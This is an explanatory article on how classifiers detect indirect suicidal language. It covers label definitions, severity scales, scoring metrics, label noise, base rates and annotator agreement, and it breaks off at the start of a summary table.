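# What classifiers can and cannot learn about indirect suicidal language from annotated text

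## Indirect suicidal language and how classifiers are trained to find it

Suicidal ideation means thinking about, wishing for or planning one's own death. People disclose it in forum posts, text messages, and conversations with helplines and chatbots. A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to a category. Researchers and companies build classifiers to find writing by people who may need help.

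Some of that writing is direct, or explicit, and states a wish or a plan to die. Indirect, or implicit, suicidal language only suggests one, through hints, metaphor, farewells or talk of being a burden. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) describes much of the suicidal expression on social media as implicit, and cites a 2024 review reporting that most detection methods succeed on explicit posts and fail on indirect ones. It also cites a 2003 clinical finding that 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their final conversations. That is a good reason not to wait for a direct statement, but it doesn't show that those patients hinted at the thoughts they denied, and a classifier can't detect hints if the text contains none.

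Early research used suicide notes and word lists. The review *Suicidal Ideation Detection* (2019) cites studies that sorted the emotions in suicide notes and a 2014 study that searched Chinese microblogs with psychological lexicons. Researchers then turned to fine-tuning, in which a language model already trained on a large body of general text is trained further on labelled examples. *A Survey of Large Language Models in Mental Health Disorder Detection* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2025) traces the work from the language model BERT, through versions adapted to mental-health text, to large models such as GPT-4 that can attempt the task from written instructions. Chatbots have since made detection a matter of product safety and law. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2025 report that more than 1.2 million users a week had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal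 planning or intent. As worded, that count excludes indirect language. The paper also cites a California law, in effect since January 1, 2026, that requires operators of companion chatbots to measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods and to direct users who express it to crisis help.

### Four things a label can stand for

Suppose someone writes, "The world would be better off without me." A classifier learns from labeled examples, so somebody has to decide which category this sentence belongs in. The label might record what the text says, or what its author feels, intends, or later does.

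Any reader can see that the author thinks others would gain from their absence, but it is harder to tell what the author feels. The sentence mentions neither death nor a wish for it. In *Predicting Next‐Day Passive Suicidal Ideation in At‐Risk Youth*, Kentopp, Francisco and colleagues (2026) surveyed 78 adolescents daily for four weeks after they left psychiatric hospital. One item was almost the same sentence: "The people in my life would be happier without me." The researchers scored the answer as perceived burdensomeness and asked about the wish to be dead in a separate question. According to the interpersonal theory, a leading theory of suicide, feeling like a burden is enough to bring on a wish to be dead, so the sentence is evidence of suicidal ideation even though the author does not report any.

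Feeling like a burden does not imply an intention to act, since a person can feel that way for years and never think of acting. Only follow-up can establish what the writer later does. Feelings and acts are related to some degree. *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011) reports on 124 adolescents who had recently made or begun a suicide attempt. Those who had ever had suicidal thoughts with some intent to act had higher odds of another attempt during the study than those whose thoughts had never included intent. But predictions based on those odds would still be wrong for many people, and the study assessed intent through a clinician's questions rather than inferring it from a sentence.

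Labels also differ in what they are meant to measure. Krishnan and colleagues describe theirs as a proxy for the intensity of response that a post warrants. They stress that it does not measure suicide risk, because a psychiatrist read one post with no interview, no history and no knowledge of what happened afterwards. They also separate the risk to an author from the harmfulness of content, since a quiet farewell may be harmless to readers but raise alarm about its author, and someone in no danger may post dangerous instructions.

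In *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on indirect language using texts written by a language model. They prompted the model to turn patterns of negative thinking into everyday scenes, such as a factory closure, and kept the 1,308 texts that two annotators agreed contained suicidal ideation. These texts don't express any person's feelings or intentions, so their labels can only record how readers interpreted them.

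### Passive and active ideation, and the severity levels

Clinicians divide suicidal ideation into passive ideation, a wish to be dead or not to exist with no thought of bringing it about, and active ideation, which is any thought of ending one's own life. Passive ideation is less severe, but Kentopp and colleagues cite evidence linking it to later attempts. They also cite a large meta-analysis that put its lifetime prevalence at nearly 11% in general population samples and as high as 50% among psychiatric patients. Passive ideation matters here because indirect language often points to a passive wish, if it points to ideation at all.

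The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a clinical interview scale, orders suicidal ideation in five steps: a wish to be dead, non-specific active thoughts, thoughts that include a method, some intent to act, and intent with a specific plan. Behaviour is a separate domain that covers attempts, preparations and self-injury without suicidal intent. In the short screening version, Columbia University's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2026), an interviewer who hears yes to the question about thoughts of killing oneself goes on to ask about method, intention and plan. Someone labelling a Reddit post can't ask follow-up questions and has to rely on what the author wrote.

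Text researchers have therefore adapted the scale. In *Characterization of time-variant and time-invariant assessment of suicidality on Reddit*, Gaur, Aribandi and colleagues (2021) point out that the clinical categories would count a recovered person as having ideation if they described past suicidal thoughts to encourage others. For forums like Reddit, they used two extra classes: Supportive, for people helping others, and Indicator, for people who sympathise with someone else by mentioning risk factors such as a bereavement. Later projects mostly dropped Supportive and kept four levels: Indicator, Ideation, Behaviour and Attempt.

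The same names have been given different definitions. The table compares the definitions from a 2026 research competition, the IEEE BigData Cup, as set out in *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (Feng, Martin and colleagues, 2026), with those a psychiatrist wrote for *Beyond the Flag*.

| Level | IEEE BigData Cup 2026 | Psychiatrist's scheme |
|---|---|---|
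| Indicator | No explicit mention of suicide | Suicide comes up in passing, as in worry about someone else; no clear personal risk |
| Ideation | Explicit suicidal expression, no plan | Passive ideation or marked distress, including hopelessness and feeling like a burden |
| Behaviour | Suicidal expression with self-harm or a plan | Active ideation with signs such as urgency or thoughts of a method |
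| Attempt | A recent or past attempt | A past or imminent attempt, a goodbye, or immediate plans to act |

Read literally, the Cup's rules put "The world would be better off without me" at Indicator, the lowest level, while the psychiatrist's scheme puts it at Ideation. A farewell that never mentions death gets the lowest level under the Cup's definitions and the highest under the psychiatrist's. Annotators may well depart from a written rule when a post worries them, but the rule in the first column assigns all indirect language to Indicator. *Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Semi-Supervised Learning* (2024) describes the same rule in an earlier edition of the competition. Both schemes also differ from the C-SSRS, which treats a plan as the highest level of ideation and not as behaviour.

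The label an annotator chooses also depends on how much of a user's history they read. In *Suicidal Comment Tree Dataset*, Li and Zhao (2025) had two annotators label 500 cases, each a series of three posts by one Reddit user. The annotators labelled the last post once alone and once together with the two earlier posts and the replies to them. With the added context, they chose a higher level in 171 cases and a lower one in none. This is partly because the labelling rules put a user at the Attempt level for any past attempt, however old, so extra history could hardly lower a label. Still, in about a third of the cases, the annotators learned something from the earlier posts and replies that they could not learn from the last post alone.

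### How a classifier learns from labels

In supervised training, researchers collect and label text, fit a model to the labels, and test the model on text not used in training. The 2026 Cup is a typical case.

The organisers collected posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum where people seek support over suicidal thoughts. Trained annotators then assigned levels to 1,635 posts by 153 users: 611 Indicator, 519 Ideation, 391 Behaviour and 114 Attempt. Many other datasets start from a keyword search, as Li and Zhao note. Such a search will mostly return posts that use suicide-related words, so much indirect language is lost before annotation begins.

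To fit a model, Feng and colleagues took two versions of Qwen2.5, a general-purpose language model with openly available weights, and trained a small set of added weights on the labelled posts. For each post *x* the model gives a probability to each of the four levels. Training adjusts the weights to shrink a loss, which for a single post is

loss = −log *p*(*y* | *x*),

where *y* is the level the annotators chose. If the model gave that level a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it gave 0.1, the loss is 2.3. Over many posts the model moves towards whatever the annotators did. The author's feelings, intentions and later acts appear nowhere in the formula. If the annotators filed talk of being a burden under Indicator, the model that files it there has the lowest loss.

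The team split the posts into five parts, trained a model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been tested. They kept all of a user's posts in the same part so that a model couldn't score better by recognizing a person's style and circumstances from training.

A prompted model is a large language model that receives written instructions for the task and no further training on it. The prompt in *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), for instance, describes the model as an expert in analysing Reddit posts for suicide risk, defines each of the four levels in a sentence or two, and instructs the model to choose one. To move talk of being a burden from one level to another, researchers would edit the prompt, whereas with a trained classifier they would have to relabel posts and retrain it. They still need labelled posts to find out how often a prompted model is right, so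 what a label stands for still matters when they test the model.

### Where labels come from

Labels for this work have five main sources:

- Forum membership: a post counts as a case because it appeared in a suicide-support forum.
- A stated diagnosis: a user counts as a case after writing that they have a condition such as depression.
- A reader's judgement: a clinician, trained annotator or crowdworker reads the text and picks a category.
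- A questionnaire: the author, or a caller or patient, answers set questions about their thoughts.
- A recorded outcome: a hospital record, death register or follow-up study shows a later attempt or death.

Forum membership and stated diagnoses are proxy labels that are easy to collect by the hundred thousand but only loosely tied to any one author's mental state. Human readers base their labels on the text. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Mental Health*, also found studies in which a language model did the annotating instead of a human reader.

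Questionnaires measure feeling and intention more directly, provided someone asks and the person answers. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), helpline operators recorded the five C-SSRS ideation items for each call. The researchers counted a call as at-risk if either of the two less severe items was present and as high risk if any of the three more severe items was. The operators also had codes for items they had not asked and items the caller had not answered, so the researchers could tell a missing answer from a "no", which they could not do with a forum post. Answers can also depend on when the question is asked. *Who and what retrospective risk assessments miss* examines adolescents who reported suicidal thoughts in surveys at the moment they had them but denied them when asked later.

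### How researchers score a classifier

The scores all compare a classifier's output with the labels. In an invented set of 100 posts, 20 are labelled as cases, of which 12 use direct language and 8 use indirect language.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, direct language | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Cases, indirect language | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Non-cases | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

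Recall is the share of cases that the classifier flags, here 15 of 20, or 0.75. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are cases, here 15 of 25, or 0.60, and it would fall if cases were rarer. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67. The same calculation for the non-cases, with a recall of 70/80 and a precision of 70/75, gives 0.90. Macro F1 averages the two categories with equal weight, giving 0.78. Weighted F1 weights each category by its size and gives 0.86, because most posts are non-cases, which are easier to classify. Accuracy is 0.85, but a classifier that flagged no posts would still reach 0.80.

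None of these figures shows that the classifier caught every direct case but only 3 of the 8 indirect ones, a recall of 0.38. Measuring this difference requires labels that mark which cases are indirect.

AUC is calculated from a classifier's scores, before anyone sets a threshold for flagging. It is the share of all pairs of one case and one non-case in which the case has the higher score. With 20 cases and 80 non-cases, there are 1,600 pairs, and if the case scores higher in 1,360 of them, the AUC is 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5. Kentopp and colleagues reached 0.90 in predicting adolescents' passive ideation the next day, but they used the adolescents' own daily ratings and no text.

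The best combination of models that Feng and colleagues tried had a weighted F1 of 0.84 on the Cup's 1,635 posts, against 0.76 for an older, smaller model trained on the same labels. *Beyond Risk Prediction* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives results by risk level for a system with a weighted F1 of 0.81. It found 513 of the 611 Indicator posts, a recall of 0.84, and 73 of the 114 Attempt posts, a recall of 0.64. The system also had to name the phrases behind each judgement, but its designers added a rule that Indicator posts have no such phrases. The rule is consistent with the Cup's definitions, but it prevents the system from marking any phrase as a worrying hint in posts it places at Indicator, the lowest level.

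*Beyond the Flag* compares classifiers on 516 posts labelled by a psychiatrist. A simple model trained on word frequencies had 57% accuracy, second only to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model given a prompt, at 59%. But the trained model scored only 0.40 on macro F1, which weights every level equally, while Haiku scored 0.56. The trained model never predicted Ideation, the level that includes passive wishes and talk of being a burden. It lost little accuracy as a result because only 54 posts were at that level. Some of Haiku's lead may come from the fact that the psychiatrist who labelled the posts also wrote its prompt.

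## Limits that follow from ambiguous text, noisy labels and rare events

A better model or more training data could raise the scores on those 516 posts, but some errors would remain with any model because they come from ambiguous text, noisy labels or the rarity of true cases.

### When people in different states write the same sentence

Suppose 100 people write, "The world would be better off without me," and 30 of them have suicidal ideation. A classifier that reads only this sentence has to give the same answer for all 100. It makes 70 errors if it flags everyone and 30 if it flags no one, so more training cannot bring it below 30 errors.

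Statisticians call the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach the Bayes error. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, give it as

Bayes error = E[min(*η*(*x*), 1 − *η*(*x*))],

where *η*(*x*) is the probability that the author of text *x* is a true case and E is the average over all texts. For the sentence above, the smaller of 0.3 and 0.7 is 0.3. A text adds little to the total if nearly all of its authors are cases, or nearly none, which is probably one reason why direct language is easier to classify.

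Context can lower this error. Suppose the classifier also sees each person's earlier messages, and that 60% of the people with ideation had written about having no future, against 10% of the others. Bayes' rule gives the probability of ideation for someone who had:

(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72.

For someone who had not, the probability is 0.12 / 0.75 = 0.16. The best classifier now flags the first 25 people and clears the other 75. It makes 7 false alarms and misses 12 cases, for a total of 19 errors instead of 30. Weaker context might not help at all. If the shares were 40% and 30%, the two probabilities would be 0.36 and 0.27, so the best classifier would still clear everyone and make 30 errors.

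*SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Chinese group chats on Telegram. One user wrote in alarming words about dying, but a friend's reply showed that the user had just lost a game, and psychologists judged the risk low. Another user wrote only about leaving, but the conversation was about life having no meaning, and the psychologists judged the risk high. Some messages mean nothing without their context. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of the mental-health chatbot Ash who explained a private code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts and their intensity. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's safety classifier did not react.

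In practice the gain from context can be small. Wang and colleagues tested language models on either a whole stretch of chat or only the one suspicious message. Of the 21 models with listed scores, 18 did worse with the single message, but often not by much. The macro F1 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, fell from 0.76 to 0.73. The other three did better without the context. Extra information cannot raise the Bayes error, but a real model may use it badly. The researchers had also selected the messages using a list of 3,508 signal words, so most messages probably already contained a strong clue.

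Their test may also be easier than real chats, because they discarded ambiguous items on which annotators did not reach consensus. They also had 17 language models label 11,189 conversations, and left out the 36% on which no label won two-thirds of the votes. Dropping these items makes the labels more consistent but removes many of the cases in which the Bayes error is high.

Researchers can estimate the Bayes error by asking several annotators about each text and using the share who choose a category as *η*(*x*). For suicidal language, this measures how much readers disagree, as annotation studies have done, rather than how much people who write the same words differ in whether they have suicidal ideation. If every reader found the sentence about being better off gone harmless, the estimate would be zero, even if 30 in 100 people who wrote it had ideation. The estimate can also be too high.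 Ushio and colleagues describe a set of photographs that annotators had seen only in shrunken form. The estimated Bayes error for this set was larger than the actual error of an image classifier. Annotators who see one post without its history may likewise disagree about posts that a classifier with the history could classify correctly.

Ambiguity can also make it hard to distinguish active suicidal ideation with intent from active ideation without it. *Evaluating Reasoning LLMs for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude models often confused the two. The paper suggests that many posts don't state intent and that hopeless language can be read in several ways. If so, a larger model reading the same posts would make many of the same errors. More context might help, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive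 conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry signs of distress from one conversation into later ones.

### What wrong labels do to a test and to training

Suppose 100 of 1,000 authors are truly at risk. Annotators label 80% of these 100 as at risk and 95% of the other 900 as not at risk.

| | Labelled at risk | Labelled not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly at risk | 80 | 20 | 100 |
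| Not at risk | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Consider a dataset in which 100 authors are at risk and 125 are labelled as at risk, but only 80 are in both groups. A perfect detector would flag the 100 authors at risk and nobody else. Scored against the labels, it would have a precision of 0.80 (80 of its 100 flags match), a recall of 0.64 (it found 80 of the 125 labelled cases) and an F1 of 0.71. A detector that copied every label would rank higher, with an F1 of 1, even though it would miss 20 people at risk and raise 45 false alarms.

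The labels in some real data are worse. *A validation study of PHQ-9 suicide item* (Chung, Hanley and colleagues) compared one question from a depression questionnaire with the C-SSRS in 2,677 outpatients with mood disorders. The question was positive for 75% of the patients who were positive on the C-SSRS and negative for 74% of the rest. Overall, 32% of patients were positive on the question, against 12% on the C-SSRS. If researchers used the question as their label, a classifier that reproduced the C-SSRS result perfectly would have a precision of 0.75, a recall of only 0.28 and an F1 of 0.40. The C-SSRS can also be wrong, and part of the disagreement arises because the two instruments ask about somewhat different things.

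What a classifier learns from wrong labels depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. If annotators make their errors at random, and a share *p* of the authors of some kind of text are truly at risk, the share they label as at risk, which is the probability the model learns, is

0.80*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.05 + 0.75*p*.

For texts whose authors are all at risk, the model learns a probability of 0.80, and for texts where none are, it learns 0.05. A cut-off of 0.5 classifies both correctly, so the model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. But the label errors average out only if there are enough similar texts, and even then only in part. The learned probability reaches 0.5 only when *p*, the share of authors at risk, reaches 0.6, so the model wrongly classifies texts as not at risk when between 50% and 60% of their authors are. Random errors in the test labels also affect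 the score, and more test posts would only let researchers measure the perfect detector's 0.71 more precisely.

Suppose that the 20 authors whom the annotators missed had all written about being a burden, as could happen under the Cup's rules. More data labeled the same way would only strengthen the model's tendency to classify such talk as harmless. The table would look the same as if the errors were random. To find the problem, researchers would need to check the labels against something other than the rule that produced them.

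*Before the Labels* (2026) reports that 2,237 passages about suicide attempts in clinical records had the label "unsure", and 17% of these contained words of uncertainty. Another 770 concerned attempts with unspecified intent, and 68% of these referred to the past. Some research pipelines merge both groups with the negative examples. A classifier trained on the merged data would tend to learn that a clinician's doubt or a past attempt means there was no attempt.

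### When true cases are rare

Suppose a classifier screens a million people, of whom 0.15% are true cases. That figure comes from *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025), which reports it as the share of weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The classifier has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, so it flags 1% of the people who are not cases.

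| | False alarm rate 1% | False alarm rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Cases missed | 150 | 150 |
| False alarms | 9,985 | about 999 |
| Precision | 12% | 57% |
| Precision on a test set that is half cases | 98.9% | 99.9% |

In the first column, about seven of every eight flags are wrong, even though the classifier flags 90% of cases and only 1% of non-cases. There are 666 non-cases for every case, so false alarms far outnumber correct flags. The two versions look almost equally good on a balanced test set. A test with 500 non-cases would produce about five false alarms at the higher rate and perhaps one or none at the lower, too few to measure the difference well.

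Krishnan and colleagues took all of their posts from crisis forums and chose them for a purpose rather than at random. They warn that the mix of levels in their data therefore cannot be used to estimate a platform's base rate, the number of alerts or the precision in use. They plan to add ordinary Reddit posts and to measure precision for a fixed number of alerts.

Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for Ash's developer, measured precision on 600 random conversations from Ash. Clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. A language model flagged those six and five others, so its precision was 55% and its false alarm rate was 0.8%. Six cases are too few to estimate its recall precisely, and it could plausibly be as low as 54%. The base rate of 1% also comes from an app for people who want mental-health support. With the same error rates and a base rate of 0.15%, precision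 would be about 15%.

Predicting what people later do is harder still. In *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*, Belsher and colleagues (2019) reviewed 17 cohort studies with 64 models and more than 14 million participants in five countries. Most of the models had overall accuracy of at least 0.80. Yet for most of them, precision (also called positive predictive value) was 0.01 or less for suicide death, meaning that at least 99 of every 100 people flagged did not die by suicide during the study. They concluded that the models were not ready for clinical use.

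Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies and reached a similar conclusion. In the cohort studies of suicide, the pooled recall was 45% and the false alarm rate about 5%, so a flag was roughly ten times as common among people who died by suicide as among those who did not. They used Bayes' rule to apply the same ratio of ten to three cases with different base rates. Precision was 0.1% for suicide in the general population over a year, where the base rate was 0.01%. It was 17% for suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm, where the base rate was 2%, and 66% for repeated self-harm after such treatment, where the base rate was 16%.

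They also explain why some published figures look much better. In Edgcomb's 2023 study, one of the 53, precision was 90% among 600 children in emergency departments, but 47% of those children were cases. With the same error rates and a base rate of 1.5%, precision would be about 14%. The same arithmetic applies to a text classifier, though its error rates may differ because most of these models used health records and not the text of conversations.

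### How the cost of each error sets the threshold

Whether a precision of 12% is too low depends on what happens to the people flagged. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that critics rely too much on predictive value, which is always low for a rare outcome. They write that a low value may not be a problem if a flag does no harm and the response has other benefits.

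*Accuracy requirements for cost-effective suicide risk prediction among primary care patients*, by Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, estimates how accurate a model must be to justify the cost of intervening. In their simulation, follow-up contact costing $96 a year was worth the cost if at least 0.8% of the people flagged would attempt suicide. Cognitive behavioural therapy, at $1,088 a year, prevented more attempts but required at least 1.7%. Some existing models exceed both thresholds. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, 5.4% of patients in the top 5% of risk scores attempted suicide within 90 days, though these patients were in specialist mental-health care and Ross and colleagues modelled primary care.

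The same reasoning gives a rule for the threshold. If missing a case costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, flagging someone whose probability of being a case is *p* pays off when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The threshold is 1% if a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, and 10% if it is as bad as nine.

Suppose the classifier from the table has a stricter setting, with a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Among a million people, it finds 900 cases and raises about 1,000 false alarms. The looser setting finds 450 more cases but adds almost 9,000 false alarms, or 20 for each extra case. An operator who only shows a helpline number or asks a gentle question might well accept that. If a flag meant a call to the police, 20 unnecessary calls for each additional person found would be hard to defend. An operator could also use both settings,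 each for a different response.

The consequences of a flag also depend on who receives it. According to HCPLive's *Suicide prediction models show significant inaccuracy*, the team behind the 2019 review worried about soldiers, because their commanders often know about their health and a false flag could damage their careers. Even a harmless alert takes up staff time, and Seyedsalehi and Fazel acknowledge that clinicians may start to ignore alerts when most are false. OpenAI accepts some false positives to get useful recall, and its *Helping people when they need it most* describes tuning thresholds after its classifier had underestimated the severity of some content. Lowering a threshold catches more of that content, but with the same classifier it also adds false alarms.

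Spittal and colleagues object that a response that is easy to provide still doesn't help the people a model misses. In the outpatient study, 57% of the suicide attempts followed visits outside the top 5% for predicted risk. Spittal and colleagues would offer every patient treated for self-harm a needs assessment and effective aftercare, without using a risk score to decide who gets them. That is sensible in a hospital, but nobody could assess a million chatbot users. A chatbot can still respond kindly to someone who feels like a burden without first deciding whether that person is suicidal.

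Setting a threshold by the harm each kind of error does also requires probabilities that match how often the outcome occurs. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 167 models and found that developers had checked the calibration of only 15. Developers had raised the share of cases in the training data for 41 models, but adjusted the probabilities back to the true base rate for only one of those. The adjustment can be large. If a model trained on half cases and half non-cases gives someone a probability of 90%, the odds are 9 to 1. At a base rate of 0.15%, those odds shrink by a factor of 666, and the probability is about 1.3%. An operator who skipped this step and set the threshold at 5% would flag people whose real probability was below 0.01%.

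## What annotation studies show about agreement on risk

Researchers check calibration, like every other score, against labels, and two people who read the same post often label it differently. Researchers seldom know which posters were truly at risk, so annotators' mistakes are hard to count. Researchers can instead count how often annotators agree, and most datasets of suicidal language include a figure for agreement.

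### How kappa corrects for chance

Shing, Nair and colleagues (2018), in *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings*, collected the posts of Reddit users who had written in r/SuicideWatch. Four specialists in suicide risk read the posts of 245 users and rated each user at no, low, moderate or severe risk. Two specialists had long instructions and two had short ones, and the researchers combined each pair's ratings into a consensus. A worked example can treat each pair as one annotator.

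| Long-instructions pair | Short pair: none | Short pair: low | Short pair: moderate | Short pair: severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 38 |
| Low | 5 | 16 | 34 | 3 | 58 |
| Moderate | 1 | 0 | 56 | 14 | 71 |
| Severe | 0 | 0 | 17 | 61 | 78 |
| Total | 42 | 17 | 108 | 78 | 245 |

The pairs gave the same rating to 36 + 16 + 56 + 61 = 169 users, or 0.690 of the total. Some of these matches would occur even if nobody read the posts. Each pair rated 78 of 245 users as severe, which is 32%, so two pairs handing out ratings at random in those proportions would both choose severe for about 10% of users. Adding up the same product for all four levels gives a chance agreement of 0.272. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

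kappa = (0.690 − 0.272) / (1 − 0.272) = 0.57.

This version of kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. Yet 71 of the 76 disagreements were only one level apart, and nobody rated a user severe whom the other pair rated at no risk. Weighted kappa takes distance into account. With squared weights, a gap of one level costs 1 point, a gap of two costs 4 and a gap of three costs 9. The pairs' ratings cost 71 × 1 + 5 × 4 = 91 points, while random ratings with the same totals would cost about 540, so

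weighted kappa = 1 − 91/540 = 0.83.

With penalties of 1, 2 and 3 points, the result is 0.71. All three calculations use the same ratings. The weighted figures are higher because most disagreements on an ordered scale are small, while random ratings produce many larger gaps. Whether a small disagreement matters depends on how the ratings are used. If a service alerted a human reviewer only at the severe level, the response to the 31 users on whom the pairs split between moderate and severe would depend on which pair had labelled them.

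Two other measures are common when there are more than two annotators. Fleiss' kappa counts only exact matches as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha can be computed when some ratings are missing, and it can count near misses as partial agreement.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same users

In their short instructions, Shing and colleagues defined the four risk levels and told the experts to follow their clinical training. In the long instructions, they also listed evidence to look for, grouped into thoughts, feelings, logistics and context. The thoughts included feeling like a burden and a farewell-like attitude, so annotators could count indirect language towards a person's risk. Under both sets of instructions, a reassuring later post could not lower a rating based on an earlier one.

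Across the six possible pairings of the four experts, Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.81, just above the conventional threshold of 0.80. It was 0.84 for the two experts with long instructions and 0.77 for the two with short ones. The paper attributes the difference to the detailed instructions, and the review *Leveraging Reddit for Suicidal Ideation Detection* repeats this explanation. But each group had only two experts, and pairings of one expert from each group scored between 0.80 and 0.83, so the low figure may reflect a difference between two particular clinicians. The alphas are also much closer to the weighted kappa of 0.83 than to the exact-match kappa of 0.57, which suggests that they count near misses as partial agreement.

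The researchers then gave the long instructions to workers on CrowdFlower, a site for paid online tasks. They admitted only workers with a good record who had also rated seven clear examples correctly. Alpha among these workers was 0.55 over 865 users. On the 245 users whom the experts had also rated, the crowd's consensus matched the experts' for 123, was higher for 84 and was lower for 38. The crowd rated 96 users as severe, while the experts rated 44 as severe. Shing and colleagues consider it better to overestimate risk than to underestimate it if a flag leads to a careful review.

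The crowd was less cautious about whether a person was at any risk. It judged 18 of the users whom the experts had placed at low, moderate or severe risk (9%) to be at no risk, and 7 of the remaining users (19%) to be at risk. A classifier trained on the crowd's labels would therefore learn to miss some users at risk as well as to exaggerate severity. Lao, Lane and Suominen (2022), in *Analyzing Suicide Risk From Linguistic Features in Social Media*, trained models to separate users at any risk from the rest, and 621 of their 866 labels came from this crowd.

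People agreed least about low risk, which the instructions defined as the presence of some factors that could suggest risk. The experts rated 50 users as low risk, and the crowd gave 13 of them the same rating. The two pairs of experts did little better with each other. The pair given short instructions chose low for only 16 of the 58 users whom the other pair had rated low. Much indirect language would plausibly fall at this level or an adjacent one. The study protocol *Comparing structured versus unstructured suicide risk assessment across health professionals* describes a similar result from an experiment with written case descriptions. Psychotherapists and psychology students agreed poorly with one another, and worst about moderate risk. The therapists were only moderately consistent with their own ratings, and the students less so.

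### Agreement in other datasets

For *Knowledge-aware assessment of severity of suicide risk for early intervention* (2019), Gaur, Alambo and colleagues had four practising psychiatrists label the same 500 Reddit users according to C-SSRS guidelines. Agreement was 0.79 between pairs of psychiatrists and 0.73 across all four. The five categories included Supportive and Indicator, so some of this agreement comes from telling helpers apart from people in distress, which may be easier than judging how severe the distress is.

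More recent datasets have used very different annotators. For *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media*, Yang, Leonard and colleagues (2025) had a computer science lecturer and four computer science undergraduates label 2,499 Reddit posts. Fleiss' kappa was 0.56. Like the IEEE Cup, they put posts with no explicit mention of suicide at the lowest risk level.

Zheng, Tao and Zhou (2025), in *RSD-15K*, report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72 for three annotators with knowledge of psychology. The annotators practised on 100 posts until they matched the expert labels at least 95% of the time. All three then labelled 4,384 posts, and a single annotator labelled each of the other 10,229. Each person was to label 500 posts a day, or about one a minute over eight hours. Annotators left a post blank and reported it if they were unsure, and the team decided those posts together at the end of the day. If the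 team made these decisions before agreement was calculated, the kappa leaves out the independent judgements on the hardest posts.

*FigSIM* (Chen, Carrotte and colleagues, 2026) had one annotator from psychology and one from computing label 900 memes independently after several rounds of practice. Cohen's kappa was 0.88 for whether the meaning lay in the text, the image or both, and 0.65 for the severity of the suicidal content. Agreement was lowest on the features that make suicidal language indirect, with a kappa of 0.58 for whether a viewer needed background knowledge to understand the meme and 0.56 for the type of figurative language.

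Rare labels cause a different problem. For *CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), a test set covering several kinds of crisis, two clinicians labelled three rounds of 60 Reddit posts each, and the team revised the guidelines after each round. In the third round, kappa was 0.92 for current passive ideation but −0.02 for past passive ideation. A kappa of −0.02 would result if each clinician applied the label to one post and they chose different posts. They would have agreed that the label did not apply to the other 58, but chance alone produces almost the same agreement when a label is this rare.

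Byun and colleagues therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which assumes little chance agreement when a label is rare. AC1 was 0.97 for past passive ideation, so two clinicians can have a nearly perfect AC1 without ever giving the label to the same post. The mean AC1 across labels was 0.96. The team took this as evidence of strong reliability, and from the fourth round onwards only one clinician labelled each post.

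*Suicide Risk and Protective Factors in Online Support Forum Posts* (Chancellor, Sumner and colleagues, 2021) took a socioecological approach, which considers a person's relationships, community and circumstances as well as their symptoms. Annotators marked risk factors, such as money problems or a bereavement, and protective factors, such as supportive friends, rather than assigning a single level of risk. Two raters tested the scheme on 20 posts, with 20 more for the difficult items. Agreement (AC1) was 1.00 for legal problems and 0.64 for relationship problems. However, only 2% of posts in the final sample mentioned a legal problem, so perfect agreement on 20 posts may rest on a single case.

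Agreement was lowest (AC1 = 0.57) for symptoms or diagnoses of mental illness other than suicidality, even though the team had already narrowed this item from depressed mood to explicit statements. They had also removed very short posts, which annotators found too hard to label. Still, 11 of the 200 posts in the final sample had no risk or protective factor, and most of these were very short. One was a single line about the calm that comes after making a decision. A reader might well find that line alarming, but it contains no circumstance the scheme could record.

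| Dataset | Annotators | Unit | Items with more than one annotator | Agreement |
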